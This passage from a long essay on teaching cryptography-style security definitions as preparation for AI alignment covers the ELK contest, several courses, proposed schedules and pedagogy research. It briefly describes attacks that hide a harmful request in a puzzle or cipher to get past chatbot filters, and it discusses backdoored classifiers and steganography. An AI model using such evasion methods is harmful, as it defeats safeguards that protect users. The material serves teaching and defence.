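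The situation in a counterexample need not be likely. The Center was working on the worst case and said that such situations might or might not come up in practice. A good counterexample therefore shows that a strategy isn't guaranteed to work, but it doesn't show that the strategy would fail on a real model. At the time of the contest, the Center could describe a failure for every training strategy it had thought of.

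### The contest

In January and February 2022 the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for new strategies. According to its summary of the results, it received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000 in total, made up of 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000, averaging about $7,800, and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000. *ELK First Round Contest Winners* reports that an early round covered 30 proposals from 25 people and awarded $70,000 to eight of them.

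The judges wrote that the number and quality of submissions surprised them, and that several contained perspectives, tricks or counterexamples new to them. But most proposals explored approaches the Center had already considered. The judges had underestimated how much different people would converge on the same ideas.

This convergence helps teachers because the Center published the main families of proposals, grouped by the counterexamples that defeat them. A teacher can give students one of these proposals, ask for a case that breaks it, and compare their answers with the published counterexample. The contest is weaker evidence that the exercise develops skill, because the entrants chose to take part, nobody measured what they could do beforehand, and prizes for promising ideas don't show that any idea worked.

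Builder-and-breaker practice also teaches something different from a security game. Two students can run an attack on a pseudorandom generator to settle whether it succeeds, but in the vault example they have to argue about whether the imaginary reporter is a plausible result of training, and a stubborn builder can refuse to concede. It helps to have a third student referee and to require the breaker to write the case down before the builder replies.

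### No agreed definition of alignment

Researchers have no accepted definition of alignment, the larger goal that honest reporting is supposed to serve. In his 2025 slides, after listing attacks on the filters that companies put around chatbots, Vaikuntanathan writes that "we still do not have definition(s) of alignment!" In their February 2026 lecture, Goldwasser and Vaikuntanathan list formalizing "doing what humans want" as an open difficulty. They want a definition that stays valid when a system optimizes hard for it and as systems become more capable. The cryptographic method can't supply this. It helps people state a goal precisely once they know roughly what would count as failure, and they don't agree on that for alignment as a whole.

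One reply is that partial definitions are still useful. The watermark definition is precise even though it doesn't define good writing, and the backdoor definitions don't define a good loan decision. Each compares a system with an existing reference, such as the unmarked model or the honest training method. Alignment as a whole lacks such a reference, but some problems within it may have one.

The framework of Villa and colleagues assumes a predicate, φ, that accepts or rejects each answer, but leaves open how to define φ, which is the hardest part. A system is *p*-complete if, for every efficient way of producing prompts without seeing the trained model, φ accepts the answer with probability at least *p*. In the security game, an adversary with stated access tries to make φ reject. Its advantage is its probability of success minus 1 − *p*, the highest failure rate that *p*-completeness permits.

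Suppose *p* is 0.95 and an adversary causes bad answers 30% of the time. Its advantage is 0.30 − 0.05 = 0.25. But if the system fails only 1% of the time without an attack, an adversary that raises this to 6% gets an advantage of just 0.01, even though it has made failures six times as common. A system that never gives an acceptable answer has *p* = 0, so no adversary has a positive advantage against it. The security condition means little unless *p* is high and close to the true rate of acceptable answers without an attack. A high *p* is hard to achieve for a general assistant, because a program that always prints one very difficult question counts as a way of producing prompts.

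A second predicate, ψ, excludes trivial wins. For example, an adversary who may alter the training data could teach the model that elephants can fly and then ask whether they can. In Villa and colleagues' definition, ψ takes the whole record of the game as input and rejects wins like this. They don't say in general how to write ψ, so learners must use their own judgement.

The framework gives some results without settling what φ should be. Villa and colleagues argue that a strict definition of privacy for training data conflicts with usefulness. In that definition, the adversary chooses all the training examples but one, offers two candidates for the last, and must tell from the trained model which was used. A learner can see the conflict by changing the examples one at a time, as in a proof by a sequence of games. The learner could start with 10,000 labelled photographs of cats and dogs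 and swap the labels one by one. If each swap changes the adversary's behaviour by at most 2⁻⁴⁰, all 10,000 together change it by at most about one part in 110 million. A model trained on the correct labels is then practically indistinguishable from one trained on the opposite labels, so it can't have learned to tell cats from dogs.

The conflict goes away if each swap may change the behaviour by as much as 0.001. The same sum then gives a bound of 10 for all 10,000 swaps, which rules out nothing, so the model is free to learn. Requiring a negligible advantage works well for encryption but is too strict for this problem.

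Villa and colleagues also prove that definitions can be combined. If φ requires an answer to pass both a helpfulness test and a harmlessness test, a designer can use one model to propose answers and another to accept or reject them. When each part is complete and secure for its own test, the combination is complete and secure for φ. This supports working on partial definitions, since a team can improve one part without settling the other.

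That theorem is compatible with the lecture by Goldwasser and Vaikuntanathan, though the two seem to conflict, because they assume different things about the filter. The lecture presents a proof that efficient filters are bound to fail under cryptographic assumptions, since an attacker can hide a harmful request in a puzzle that the model has time to solve and the filter doesn't. It also cites a similar attack, with the request written in a simple cipher, that worked on Gemini, DeepSeek, Grok and Mistral's chatbot. Villa and colleagues assume a filter that is already secure for its test, and they accept that it may have to be about as complex as the model it checks.

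## Fitting the material into a course

Defining a watermark or a backdoor requires some cryptography, some machine learning and a lot of drafting practice, and few courses have time for all three. Recent courses save time mainly by admitting students selectively and teaching the missing background just before students need it.

### What students must already know

Goldwasser and Vaikuntanathan's MIT course *Cryptography and Machine Learning*, taught in spring 2026, required one course in algorithms and one in machine learning, or the equivalent, but no cryptography. In the same term, Columbia's *Advanced Cryptography* (2026), a graduate seminar on cryptography and AI, required either an introductory cryptography course, two advanced theory courses, or an instructor's approval, but no machine learning. The Columbia instructors considered "mathematical maturity" and comfort with rigorous definitions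 and proofs the most important prerequisite.

The Iliad Intensive, a full-time alignment course in London, selects students for their mathematics. Iliad, an umbrella organisation for applied mathematics in AI alignment, runs the course. According to *What is the Iliad Intensive?*, students typically have a degree in mathematics, physics or theoretical computer science, and the April 2026 course took 16 of 40 applicants. But the organisers told one reader, who had taken two calculus courses and one in probability and had studied linear algebra and real analysis on their own, that this background would probably have been enough in April. Later courses may be harder to get into, and *Announcing Iliad's Fall 2026 Programs* (2026) names estimated mathematical strength as the basis for selection.

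The workshop for software developers behind Jonas Nick's Bitcoin workbook required the least background. Besides modular arithmetic and basic probability, Nick recommends preparatory reading that a colleague wrote for the participants.

### How much cryptography comes first

Goldwasser and Vaikuntanathan scheduled 26 classes of 90 minutes and gave two of them, or 3 of the 39 hours, to cryptographic basics. These came after two classes on machine learning. Their January plan had only one class on machine learning and another on adversarial examples. By April they had added the second machine-learning class and dropped the one on adversarial examples.

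The plan kept shrinking during the term. MIT closed on one class day, and by May Goldwasser and Vaikuntanathan had dropped the separate classes on differential privacy (a guarantee that a result hardly depends on any one person's data) and on making a trained model forget particular data. They had also reduced the two planned classes on alignment to one. Every version of the plan kept two classes on the basics, which suggests the lecturers saw little room to cut them. But those classes also came in the second and third weeks, before most of the delays.

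The first of the two lectures was very dense. Moraitaki and Pulling's notes cover perfect secrecy, efficient adversaries, public-key encryption, pseudorandom generators and one-way functions, in that order. Goldreich's lecture plan allows nine hours for the last two topics alone. The lecture's ninety minutes are enough to show students these definitions but leave almost no time for using them, so a teacher who copies it should add exercises.

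The notes contain a good example of a one-way function that reveals part of its input. Let *f* be a one-way function, and let *f′*(*x*, *b*) = (*f*(*x*), *b*). Inverting *f′* is as hard as inverting *f*, so *f′* is also one-way, but its output includes *b*, which can be half of the input. Students who have drafted "no adversary can find the message" as a definition of secure encryption will recognise the problem, because a scheme can meet that definition and still reveal half of the message.

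MIT's *Crypto Basics 2* (2026), the slides for the second class, cover pseudorandom functions, encryption and then machine learning. If a class of functions contains a pseudorandom function, no efficient algorithm can learn that class from examples, because a learner that predicted the function's outputs could also distinguish it from a random function. The January plan for this class included message authentication codes, but the final schedule listed the impossibility of learning instead. The lecturers seem to have chosen the basics to suit the rest of the course.

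The students also met cryptography outside those two classes. Digital signatures came up in the class on watermarks, and interactive proofs came just before the classes on verifying models. Four classes near the end were mostly about computing on encrypted data and searching a database privately.

The Columbia seminar had no class on encryption, but the instructors gave three crash courses within ordinary meetings. One covered gradient descent, the standard way of training a neural network, on the day students presented adversarial examples and backdoors. The other two covered computing on hidden data and proof systems, each alongside presentations that used it.

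Iliad's course has no module on cryptographic basics either. It runs for four weeks, with one module and about 6.5 hours of learning a day. One day covers debate and another covers steganography (hiding messages in ordinary-looking text) and backdoors, which together take 13 of about 130 hours.

On the debate day, students see a proof that a judge with limited time who listens to two debaters can settle exactly the problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. They also study why the proof may not help with real debaters, who can hide a false claim in an argument too long for anyone to check. The steganography day includes a proof that perfectly hiding a message requires a secret key with at least as much randomness as the message.

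That result has the same form as Shannon's theorem about encryption, which Moraitaki and Pulling prove by counting. Suppose there are three possible messages but only two keys. A given ciphertext decrypts to at most one message under each key, so anyone who sees it can rule out at least one of the three. A student who had worked through this small case would find the steganography proof much easier.

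For comparison, Kobeissi's 2026 summer course admits people with no background in cryptography and teaches the subject properly, with 18 topics and eight problem sets. The expected workload is 6 to 10 hours a week from 9 June to 10 October, or roughly 100 to 175 hours in total.

### What students do with the time

In their machine-learning course, Goldwasser and Vaikuntanathan based 45% of the grade on a final project, 25% on problem sets, 20% on writing up one lecture in a small group and 10% on participation. MIT's *Problem Set 1* (2026) was due on 3 April, six weeks after the second class on basics, and it opens with a problem in learning theory. MIT's full cryptography course (2025) had five problem sets and a midterm exam. Someone learning to write definitions needs earlier feedback than the machine-learning course's assignments provided.

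At Columbia, students did most of the teaching. One student presented each paper and another helped prepare, and there was a short quiz on each topic. Each student also did a research project, alone or in a pair. The proposal had to describe what the abstract would say if the project succeeded. By the progress report, the goal had to be more concrete, such as the formal statement of a theorem. A new formal definition counted as a research result, and an honest account of a failed attempt was also acceptable.

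The instructors also posted questions to think about. In the week on model stealing, in which an adversary copies a model by querying it, they asked, "How should one define security of a successful defense?" This makes a good drafting exercise. Suppose a company sells access to a spam filter that blocks 1% of messages. A student might say that the adversary wins if it produces a program that agrees with the filter on 99% of messages. Under that definition, the adversary can win without any queries by producing a program that approves every message.

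The definition has to compare the adversary with one that can't query the filter, as Goldwasser and colleagues did for backdoored inputs. It also needs a correctness condition to rule out filters that block messages at random, which are impossible to copy accurately but useless.

Columbia requires students to write all original text in their slides and projects themselves, although an AI model may proofread it. They may quote definitions and theorems from papers if they credit them. Any other use of AI is allowed, including help with code or with understanding a paper, but students must take the quizzes on their own. The instructors add that struggling with difficult material is "very important in building research skills". Similarly, students may work with AI models on MIT's problem set if they acknowledge them, but must write up the solutions without any outside help.

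Both rules would let a student ask a model for a security game and then restate it in their own words. That may be fine in a research seminar, but in a course on writing definitions, students should write the first draft without a model.

Iliad's organisers tried lectures, reading sessions, discussions, mathematics problems and coding, and found that students liked exercises, coding and variety. Lang, Udell and Gietelink Oldenziel (2026) released the April curriculum on 11 May in *The Iliad Intensive Course Materials*, partly so that people could study it alone. About 20 people contributed to the curriculum, which has lecture notes, coding problems and mathematical exercises with solutions. Each module lists its prerequisites and a faster route through the material.

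Participants mostly liked the April course and recommend it to others, but they criticized the uneven teaching and said some topics didn't seem worth including. Uneven teaching isn't surprising with so many contributors and a new subject every day, and it is a reason for a short course on definitions to keep to one method and a few problems.

The most detailed account of a teaching format comes from the Bitcoin workshop, which lasted three and a half days. cryptography-camp's *Crypto Workbook* describes a cycle that the teachers repeated throughout:

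1. An assistant introduces the next section of the workbook in about five minutes.
2. Participants work on its exercises in pairs for about 40 minutes, first reading in silence and then discussing.
3. Two pairs compare their answers for about 20 minutes.
4. One group presents its solutions, and the others hold up green, yellow or red cards to show how much explanation they need.

The teachers changed the pairs every half-day and started later days with a 15-minute quiz. At the end of each day, participants wrote on sticky notes what had become clear and what was "still fuzzy". The format needs three or four assistants, which is a lot for a small class. The teachers didn't report how many participants could write a definition afterwards.

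### What the omissions suggest

| Course | Background required | Time on cryptographic basics | Main work | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT, spring 2026 | Algorithms, machine learning | 3 of 39 scheduled hours, more later as needed | Project, problem sets, lecture notes | Most public-key cryptography and stronger attacks on encryption |
| Columbia, spring 2026 | Cryptography or two theory courses | None on encryption; crash courses on other tools | Presentations, quizzes, project | All introductory cryptography |
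| Iliad, April 2026 | Strong mathematics | None; a day each on debate and on steganography and backdoors | Daily exercises, coding, discussion | Encryption as a subject |
| Bitcoin workshop, 2025 | Modular arithmetic, basic probability | Nearly all of 3.5 days | Exercises in pairs | Encryption; machine learning |

An ordinary cryptography course covers far more. The University of Washington's spring 2026 course had separate classes on key exchange, public-key encryption, encryption that resists chosen-ciphertext attacks, signatures and lattices. The MIT basics only touch on most of these. Nick's workbook starts with algorithms, negligible functions, games and hash functions, then moves to reductions. It covers signatures in depth but has no chapter on encryption. The MIT basics and the workbook both teach efficient adversaries, small advantages and reductions, but a newcomer may need more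 than these.

The evidence for that is weak. Columbia could skip the basics because it admitted people who had already studied them or something similar. Bitcoin uses signatures to authorise payments, which explains the workbook's choice but doesn't show that encryption is a poor way to learn definitions. All four courses had other aims too, and none compared students who had learned a topic with students who hadn't.

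Another course goes further and leaves cryptography out of its weekly topics. The Fields Institute's *Mathematics for AI Safety* (2026), an autumn course in Toronto, has no formal prerequisites and three hours of lectures a week. Its topics include debate, attacks on language models and formal guarantees, and its suggested reading includes Iliad's curriculum. Students who only want an overview of alignment can evidently do without cryptography, but this course doesn't help decide what students who will write definitions need.

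Copying the timing of these courses is safer. Goldwasser and Vaikuntanathan taught signatures when watermarks required them, and the Columbia instructors taught gradient descent on the day students needed it. A teacher can start with the fewest ideas a student needs to draft something, then add each further topic when a draft fails because that topic is missing.

### A proposed 12-hour schedule

The following schedule is an untested proposal for a learner who knows discrete mathematics, including basic probability, but no cryptography. Each hour follows a shortened version of the workshop's cycle, with 5 minutes of introduction, 35 minutes of work in pairs and 20 minutes of comparing answers. Someone working alone can use the last 20 minutes to check an attack by running it, or to compare a draft with the published definition.

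| Hour | Topic | Exercise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Syntax and correctness | Say what is wrong with an Enc that always outputs zeros and one that returns the message |
| 2 | Drafting in prose | Define "secure encryption", then attack each draft with the three bad schemes (plain message, half a message, salary threshold) |
| 3 | Games and advantage | Calculate the advantage against a key whose first bit is 0 with probability 3/4 |
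| 4 | A stronger adversary | Break deterministic encryption in the many-message game |
| 5 | Pseudorandom generators | Break *G*₁, which always ends in 0, and *H*₂, which outputs its own seed |
| 6 | Trivial wins | Repair a game in which the adversary can ask for the decryption of the ciphertext it must identify |
| 7 | Secrecy and integrity | Forge a ciphertext in the scheme with a check bit |
| 8 | One proof | Prove the pseudorandom pad secure, then reuse the seed and find the step that fails |
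| 9 | Watermarks | Draft a definition and test it with the three useless watermarks |
| 10 | Repairing a definition | Use the model that answers "Yes" half the time to break the first completeness condition, then rewrite it |
| 11 | Backdoors | Write the inspector's game, then satisfy it with an honestly trained classifier that has adversarial examples |
| 12 | Honest reporting | Play builder and breaker with the diamond in the vault |

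Students start drafting definitions in hour 2, before they have seen a finished game. The first eight hours cover only cryptography because students can check their answers there, which they mostly can't do in hour 12. If the class falls behind, the teacher should drop hour 8 first, then hour 7. The last four hours should stay because they are the students' only chance to try the method on a problem outside cryptography.

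The learner needs little machine learning for hours 9 to 12. The teacher can explain in a few minutes how a language model chooses its next word and how a classifier learns from labelled examples. The MIT lecturers needed two classes for this because their students went on to read research papers.

*Provable Security Foundations* (Kobeissi, 2025) has a beginners' problem set that can serve as homework for the first few hours. It starts with problems on defining basic terms, so it suits learners who want to be sure of the vocabulary before they draft anything.

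### A proposed 40-hour schedule

This second schedule is for the same learner and is also an untested proposal. It adds practice with reductions, with faulty published definitions, and with writing a definition of the learner's own.

| Hours | Topic | Exercise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Syntax and correctness | The Enc that outputs zeros and the Enc that returns the message |
| 2–3 | Drafting in prose | Draft "secure encryption" against the three bad schemes, writing each scheme as a program |
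| 4 | Games and advantage | The biased first key bit, then Rosulek's key whose bits are 1 with probability 0.6 |
| 5 | Redrafting a game | Rosulek's exercise in which Alice refuses the all-zeros key |
| 6 | A stronger adversary | Deterministic encryption in the many-message game |
| 7 | Changing the syntax | Add a nonce to Enc, then rewrite the correctness condition and the game |
| 8 | Why keys must be long | Three messages and two keys |
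| 9 | Two styles of definition | Attack the generator that adds the XOR of its seed, once in Rosulek's form and once in Goldreich's |
| 10 | Breaking generators | *G*₁ and *H*₂ |
| 11 | Hard to invert or hidden | The one-way function that reveals half its input |
| 12–13 | A first proof | The pseudorandom pad, including the reduction *D* |
| 14 | Proofs that fail | Reuse the seed, then try to prove *H*₂ secure |
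| 15 | A second reduction | Turn a program that predicts the next bit into a distinguisher |
| 16 | Catching up | Repeat the exercise that went worst |
| 17 | Trivial wins | The decryption game and its three repairs |
| 18 | Secrecy and integrity | The scheme with a check bit |
| 19–20 | A harder exclusion rule | Find the trivial win in the first draft for onion encryption, then write a rule against it |
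| 21–22 | A faulty published definition | Recover the PIN despite OAE1, then list what users needed |
| 23 | Simulators | Show that every simulator fails for the salary scheme |
| 24 | Reading formal statements | Decide what the Lean theorem about the one-time pad proves |
| 25 | Classifiers and testing | Calculate how many random tests find a trigger that works on one input in 1,000 |
| 26–27 | Watermarks | Draft the definition, test it with the three useless watermarks and repair completeness |
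| 28 | Repeated queries | Detect the watermark that uses one fixed list of random numbers |
| 29–30 | A missing property | Write a definition that rules out forged watermarks |
| 31–32 | Backdoors | Draft the inspector's game, then exclude the honest classifier and the reused backdoored input |
| 33 | Order of moves | Show how the attacker wins if it sees the trigger before choosing its function |
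| 34–35 | Honest reporting | Two rounds of builder and breaker, with the players changing sides |
| 36 | Definitions that assume a test | Calculate the advantage in Villa and colleagues' framework when *p* is 0.95 and the real failure rate is 1% |
| 37–38 | The learner's own definition | Draft an answer to Columbia's question about defences against model stealing |
| 39 | Attack | Exchange drafts and look for useless defences and trivial wins |
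| 40 | Revision | Rewrite the draft and explain each change |

Hour 15 uses another definition from Moraitaki and Pulling's notes, under which nobody can predict the next bit of a generator's output noticeably better than by guessing. Suppose a program *P* is given the first 49 bits of *G*'s output and predicts the 50th correctly with probability 0.6. The learner builds *D*, which runs *P* on the first 49 bits of its input and outputs 1 if the prediction matches the 50th. *D* outputs 1 with probability 0.6 on an output of *G* and 0.5 on a random string, so its advantage is 0.1. This reduction is simpler than the one for the pseudorandom pad, so a learner who got stuck there can try this one first.

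Forty hours is about six days at Iliad's pace, or ten weeks at four hours a week. The slower schedule seems better for this material, because people often notice what is wrong with a draft a few days after writing it. In a full-time week, though, assistants are in the room when someone is stuck.

The schedule is easy to adapt for other students. Those who meet Columbia's prerequisites through a cryptography course could skip hours 4 to 18, apart from the exercise with Alice's key, and spend some of that time on machine learning. Students with MIT's prerequisites can skip hour 25. Mathematicians like Iliad's will probably finish the proofs early, and can use the extra time to repeat hours 37 to 40 on a problem they choose.

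## Checking whether the learner has the skill

A learner who finishes either schedule has already seen the useless schemes and trivial wins in the exercises, and may remember them. To test whether the learner can write definitions, a teacher should set an unseen problem, forbid notes and AI models, and mark the draft against a fixed list. Research on teaching gives some idea of where learners will struggle and how much of the skill will carry over to a new problem.

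### Why students find it hard

In his preface on LibreTexts, Rosulek writes that in an algorithms course he can run a sorting method on a list while students watch it work. If he runs a secure cipher, the output looks like garbage, and students learn little from it. One of his students told the class that his cryptography course wasn't exactly a lot of mathematics but was "somehow even worse". Rosulek concedes in a footnote that abstraction is the heart of mathematics, so blaming only one of them may be a false distinction.

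*Improving Learning Outcomes of Textbook Content with a Supplementary Learning Module* (Wang, 2015) cites other researchers who consider mathematics the main problem in learning cryptology. Wang's module uses very little of it. Instructors go through the arithmetic of RSA once and don't test it, and students act out a story in which an evil queen intercepts messages between a princess and a farm boy. Wang reports better results in both the related textbook material and the whole course. The module also added about two hours on the subject, which may explain some of the gain, and it trains people to use cryptographic tools, not to define security.

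Students in recent courses still have difficulty with formal reasoning. Liu and Deligiannidis (2026) write in *Integrating Theoretical Foundations with Practical Applications in Cryptography* that undergraduates with little background in security proofs have trouble with complex concepts. They responded with a term project, and their evidence that it helped is favourable student comments.

*Surprises from Mathematics Education Research* (Edwards and Ward, 2004) describes undergraduates who could state a mathematical definition correctly but relied on their own picture of the concept to answer questions. Asking a learner to recite the definition of one-time secrecy is therefore a poor test. A better test presents a case where intuition and the definition disagree. For example, the one-time pad with an extra 0 attached to every ciphertext hides messages perfectly but fails Rosulek's definition.

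Reductions are hard for a related reason. Gal-Ezer and Trakhtenbrot, in *Identification and addressing reduction-related misconceptions*, describe them as a highly abstract technique for connecting problems that often seem unrelated. *Specification and Automatic Verification of Computational Reductions* (2024) separates three kinds of exercise: understanding the problems, exploring an existing reduction, and designing a new one, which many students find particularly difficult.

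Software can help with that step. In *Tool-Assisted Learning of Computational Reductions* (2024), about 90% of the students who had completed the exercises on understanding the problems also completed the design task, in roughly two attempts on average. That figure excludes students who gave up earlier, and the students didn't really feel ready to write the same reduction on paper. A learner who repairs a definition after a program or a partner has pointed out each fault may be in the same position, so at least one test should come without feedback.

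Students also misjudge attackers in predictable ways. For *Student Misconceptions about Cybersecurity Concepts* (2018), Thompson, Herman and colleagues interviewed 25 students at three institutions as they worked through security problems aloud. They concluded that the students generally missed the subtlety of threats and defences. UMBC's *Categorizing Misconceptions of Cybersecurity Reasoning*, an early account of the interviews, lists four kinds of error: confusing two concepts, reasoning with bias, using unsound logic and getting facts wrong.

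Herman, Thompson and their colleagues (2017) used such interviews to build a multiple-choice test of about 30 questions, whose wrong answers are mistakes that students had actually made. A teacher can do the same with little work by keeping the faulty drafts from one class. The next class gets three of them and one sound definition, and has to find a useless scheme that satisfies each faulty one.

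### Studies of adversarial thinking

Security teachers have tried to measure the adversarial attitude separately, but have had trouble defining it. Hamman and Hopkinson (2016), in *Teaching Adversarial Thinking for Cybersecurity*, observe that the usual definition, "the ability to think like a hacker", makes it hard to state what students should be able to do afterwards.

Hamman's answer was to teach game theory, the mathematical study of strategic choices. The slides *Adversarial Thinking* describe a module based on Hamman's slides, which Frank Katz of Georgia Southern University (not the Jonathan Katz of Katz and Lindell) taught to 21 students in spring 2019 over five classes, or six and a quarter hours. Before and after the module, students divided 100 hours of checking among five daily log files, knowing that an insider might steal data on one of the days. Sixteen of the 19 students with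 both scores improved, a result that chance alone would rarely produce (*p* ≈ 0.001). But Katz reports no comparison group, and students may have improved because they were doing the exercise for the second time.

The scoring raises a more serious problem for teaching cryptographic definitions. Katz scored each answer against the choices of 33 computer science undergraduates who had played the attacker. If the company assigns *x* hours to the day the thief chooses, it catches the thief with probability *x*% and gains 10 points. Otherwise it loses between 1 and 5 points, depending on the day.

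| Day | Loss if the thief escapes | Share of the 33 attackers | Allocation with the highest score | Safest allocation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 1 | 0% | 0 | 7 |
| Tuesday | 2 | 36% | 0 | 14 |
| Wednesday | 3 | 46% | 100 | 21 |
| Thursday | 4 | 18% | 0 | 27 |
| Friday | 5 | 0% | 0 | 31 |

A student who puts all 100 hours on Wednesday gets the top score of 100. An insider who knew this would steal the data on Friday and never be caught, and the company would lose 5 points. The allocation in the last column limits the expected loss to about 0.35 points whichever day the insider picks, yet it scores about 42 out of 100 under Katz's formula. The exercise rewards students for predicting typical attackers, but a security definition covers every adversary within its limits, including one who knows the defence. A learner could therefore do well on Katz's test and still write weak definitions.

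In *A User Experience Study of MeetingMayhem*, Huang, Lee and colleagues (2024) tested a game with no such bias, because other players choose the attacks. Two players try to agree on a time and place to meet, while a third, who controls the network, can read, block, forward or forge their messages. Nine college students with no background in security heard a 20-minute introduction and played three 20-minute games, taking turns as the adversary. On two difficult test questions about what an adversary would do, five of the nine answered correctly. Among students who had taken a formal security course, 28% and 34% had answered them correctly.

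That is encouraging but weak evidence. Even if each of the nine students had only a 31% chance of being right, five or more would succeed about 11% of the time. Huang and colleagues also had no comparison group and didn't test the students beforehand.

Students hardly ever used digital signatures, and the researchers first attributed this to novices' known tendency to worry about secrecy and forget to check who sent a message. They then noticed that the players started with secret keys the adversary could never obtain, so ordinary encryption already proved who the sender was and nobody needed a signature. To test whether learners remember integrity, a teacher should use a problem that contains an attack secrecy alone doesn't stop.

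*Early Post-Secondary Student Performance of Adversarial Thinking* (Young and Krishnamurthi, 2021) studied a larger group, an introductory computing class at Brown University that began with 122 students and ended with 114. Most had little or no security training. Seven of their homework assignments included a short written question, such as how to trick a plagiarism detector without changing a text's meaning, or how someone might abuse a feature of the class discussion forum. In answer to the forum question, one student suggested adding a star emoji to a surname to look like a member of staff.

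Young and Krishnamurthi examined a sample of 163 answers. In 114 (70%), the student considered other people's goals or experiences, or described an unintended use of the system. They conclude that beginners can analyse systems far beyond anything they could build themselves. The finding supports letting newcomers attack definitions from the first hour, before they know much cryptography. But the questions were fairly specific, the study had no untaught comparison group, and the two people who judged the answers also worked on the course.

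*Cyber Security Educational Games for Children* (2025), a review of 91 games, found that every developer named intended learning outcomes, but many papers included no evidence that players achieved them.

### Whether the skill carries over

Transfer means applying a skill learned on one kind of problem to another kind. An alignment newcomer who practises on ciphers is relying on transfer, which psychologists have found surprisingly hard to produce.

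The best-known experiments use a puzzle about a doctor who must destroy a tumour with rays. A ray strong enough to kill the tumour would also kill the healthy tissue in its path, so the solution is to aim several weak rays from different directions that meet at the tumour. About one person in ten solves the puzzle unaided. In *Analogical Problem Solving* (1980), Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak first had people read about a general who captures a fortress by splitting an army along several roads. About three in ten of these readers solved the puzzle, and about three-quarters did after a hint that the story might help. Many readers could apply the story but didn't think to do so without the hint.

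*Schema Induction and Analogical Transfer* (Gick and Holyoak, 1983) found that people who compared two stories with the same underlying solution were more likely to solve the puzzle without a hint than people who had read only one. *Learning Through Case Comparisons* (Alfieri, Nokes-Malach and Schunn, 2013) combined 57 experiments and found that comparing cases improved learning by about half a standard deviation, enough to move an average student to roughly the 69th percentile. The gains were larger when teachers stated the general principle after the comparison. They were also larger when the test came immediately, so the average may be too optimistic for a skill that people need months later.

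Reviews of transfer between distant subjects are more discouraging. Barnett and Ceci, in *When and Where Do We Apply What We Learn?* (2002), argue that a century of research had not settled whether it happens, largely because researchers used the word "transfer" for very different things. Sala and Gobet, in *Does Far Transfer Exist?* (2017), reviewed studies of whether chess, music or memory training improves other abilities. The apparent benefits shrank to almost nothing when the comparison group did another engaging activity. Moving from encryption to watermarks is a much shorter step than moving from chess to mathematics, because encryption and watermarks both involve an adversary and a game. Honest reporting is further from encryption than watermarks are, since nobody can write its winning condition.

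Young and Krishnamurthi also looked for transfer by counting answers that mentioned an earlier assignment. Only 6 of the 163 did. This probably underestimates transfer, since students were told to be brief and may have used earlier ideas without mentioning them. For example, more students tried odd characters when testing how websites handle names than had tried them on the plagiarism detector a week earlier, although Young and Krishnamurthi don't claim that the first exercise caused the change.

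This research suggests teaching with at least two unlike domains and comparing them explicitly. Both proposed schedules include encryption, watermarks and backdoors, but a class can work through all three without noticing what they share. A teacher could show students the encryption scheme that sends the message in the clear and the watermark whose Detect always returns true, and ask what the two have in common before stating the principle that something useless can satisfy a single requirement.

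Gick and Holyoak's hint also suggests a two-stage test. Learners first draft a definition for 40 minutes with no help. The teacher then hands out the six headings of the scoring sheet below, and learners revise for 20 minutes in a different colour. Someone whose score jumps in the second stage knows the parts but doesn't yet think of them unprompted, and needs more varied practice rather than more explanation.

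### A scoring sheet for an unseen problem

The sheet below is an untested proposal. It awards up to two points for each of six parts, for a maximum of 12.

| Part | 0 points | 1 point | 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax | No algorithms named | Algorithms named, but an input or output is unclear | Another person could write the function headers |
| Correctness | Missing | Present, but too weak for ordinary users' needs | Excludes systems that ordinary users couldn't use |
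| Adversary's powers | A motive, or one particular attack | Access stated, with a gap in the limits | States what the adversary sees and chooses, how often, and in how much time |
| Winning condition | A person would have to judge | A program could decide, but it measures the wrong thing | A program decides, and the advantage has the right baseline |
| Trivial wins | One remains, and the learner didn't look | The learner finds one but excludes too much or too little | The learner excludes it and argues that it isn't a real failure |
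| Useless scheme | None tried | One tried, but the draft still allows it | One tried, and the draft repaired or shown to reject it |

The last line matters more than the total. If the marker can find a useless system that satisfies the final draft, the draft shouldn't pass, however well the learner did on the other lines.

The baseline is the success rate an adversary could reach without a real attack. *Secrecy and Verifiability* (2026), an introduction to electronic voting, explains that it is usually 1/2 when the adversary has to guess a hidden bit and close to 0 when the adversary has to achieve something specific. Many machine-learning problems fit neither case, and learners who copy a baseline from encryption will get them wrong.

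Two people should mark the same answers separately before anyone relies on the sheet. Their agreement is usually measured with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance. It equals (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement). Suppose two markers each give full marks for a part to 80% of answers. They would agree 68% of the time by chance, because 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. If they agree on 84%, kappa is only (0.84 − 0.68) ÷ 0.32 = 0.5. Young and Krishnamurthi needed several rounds of revision to reach 0.93, and they still had to group several kinds of insight under one heading because they couldn't separate them reliably. They suggest that more structured questions would help, which is another reason to give out the headings in the second stage.

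### A weak answer and a good one

In the test problem, a version of Columbia's question, a company sells access to a spam filter and the learner has to define a successful defence against model stealing. Learners who followed the 40-hour schedule have already drafted an answer, so they need a different problem, such as defining what it means for a company to have removed one person's data from a trained model.

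Here is a weak answer:

> A defence is successful if an attacker who can query the protected filter cannot reconstruct its weights, except with negligible probability.

The learner's definition scores 2 out of 12, one point for stating that the attacker can query the filter and one for a winning condition that a program could check. The learner hasn't specified what a defence takes as input or returns, how many queries the attacker gets, or what the filter must still do for customers.

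The winning condition is wrong because it requires the attacker to recover the exact weights, when the definition should stop the attacker from copying the filter's behaviour. The first classroom draft of secure encryption has the same flaw, since it protects the key rather than the message. An attacker can copy a neural network's behaviour exactly while storing its neurons in a different order, and so never hold the original list of weights. A defence that adds 128 unused random bits to the stored weights also satisfies the draft, because no answer depends on those bits and the attacker can guess them only with probability 2⁻¹²⁸. The filter's behaviour is still as easy to copy as before.

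A good answer starts with the syntax. Train turns private data into a filter *f*, and Protect turns *f* into a service *S* that customers call.

```
model_stealing(A):
    f := Train(private data)
    S := Protect(f)
    A knows Train and Protect, and has public sample messages
    A may call S up to q times, on messages it chooses
    h := A's output, a program that cannot call S
    A wins if score(h, f) >= 0.9
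```

The score is the average of two figures, measured on fresh messages: the share of the messages *f* blocks that *h* also blocks, and the share of the messages *f* approves that *h* also approves. A program that approves everything scores (0 + 1)/2 = 0.5.

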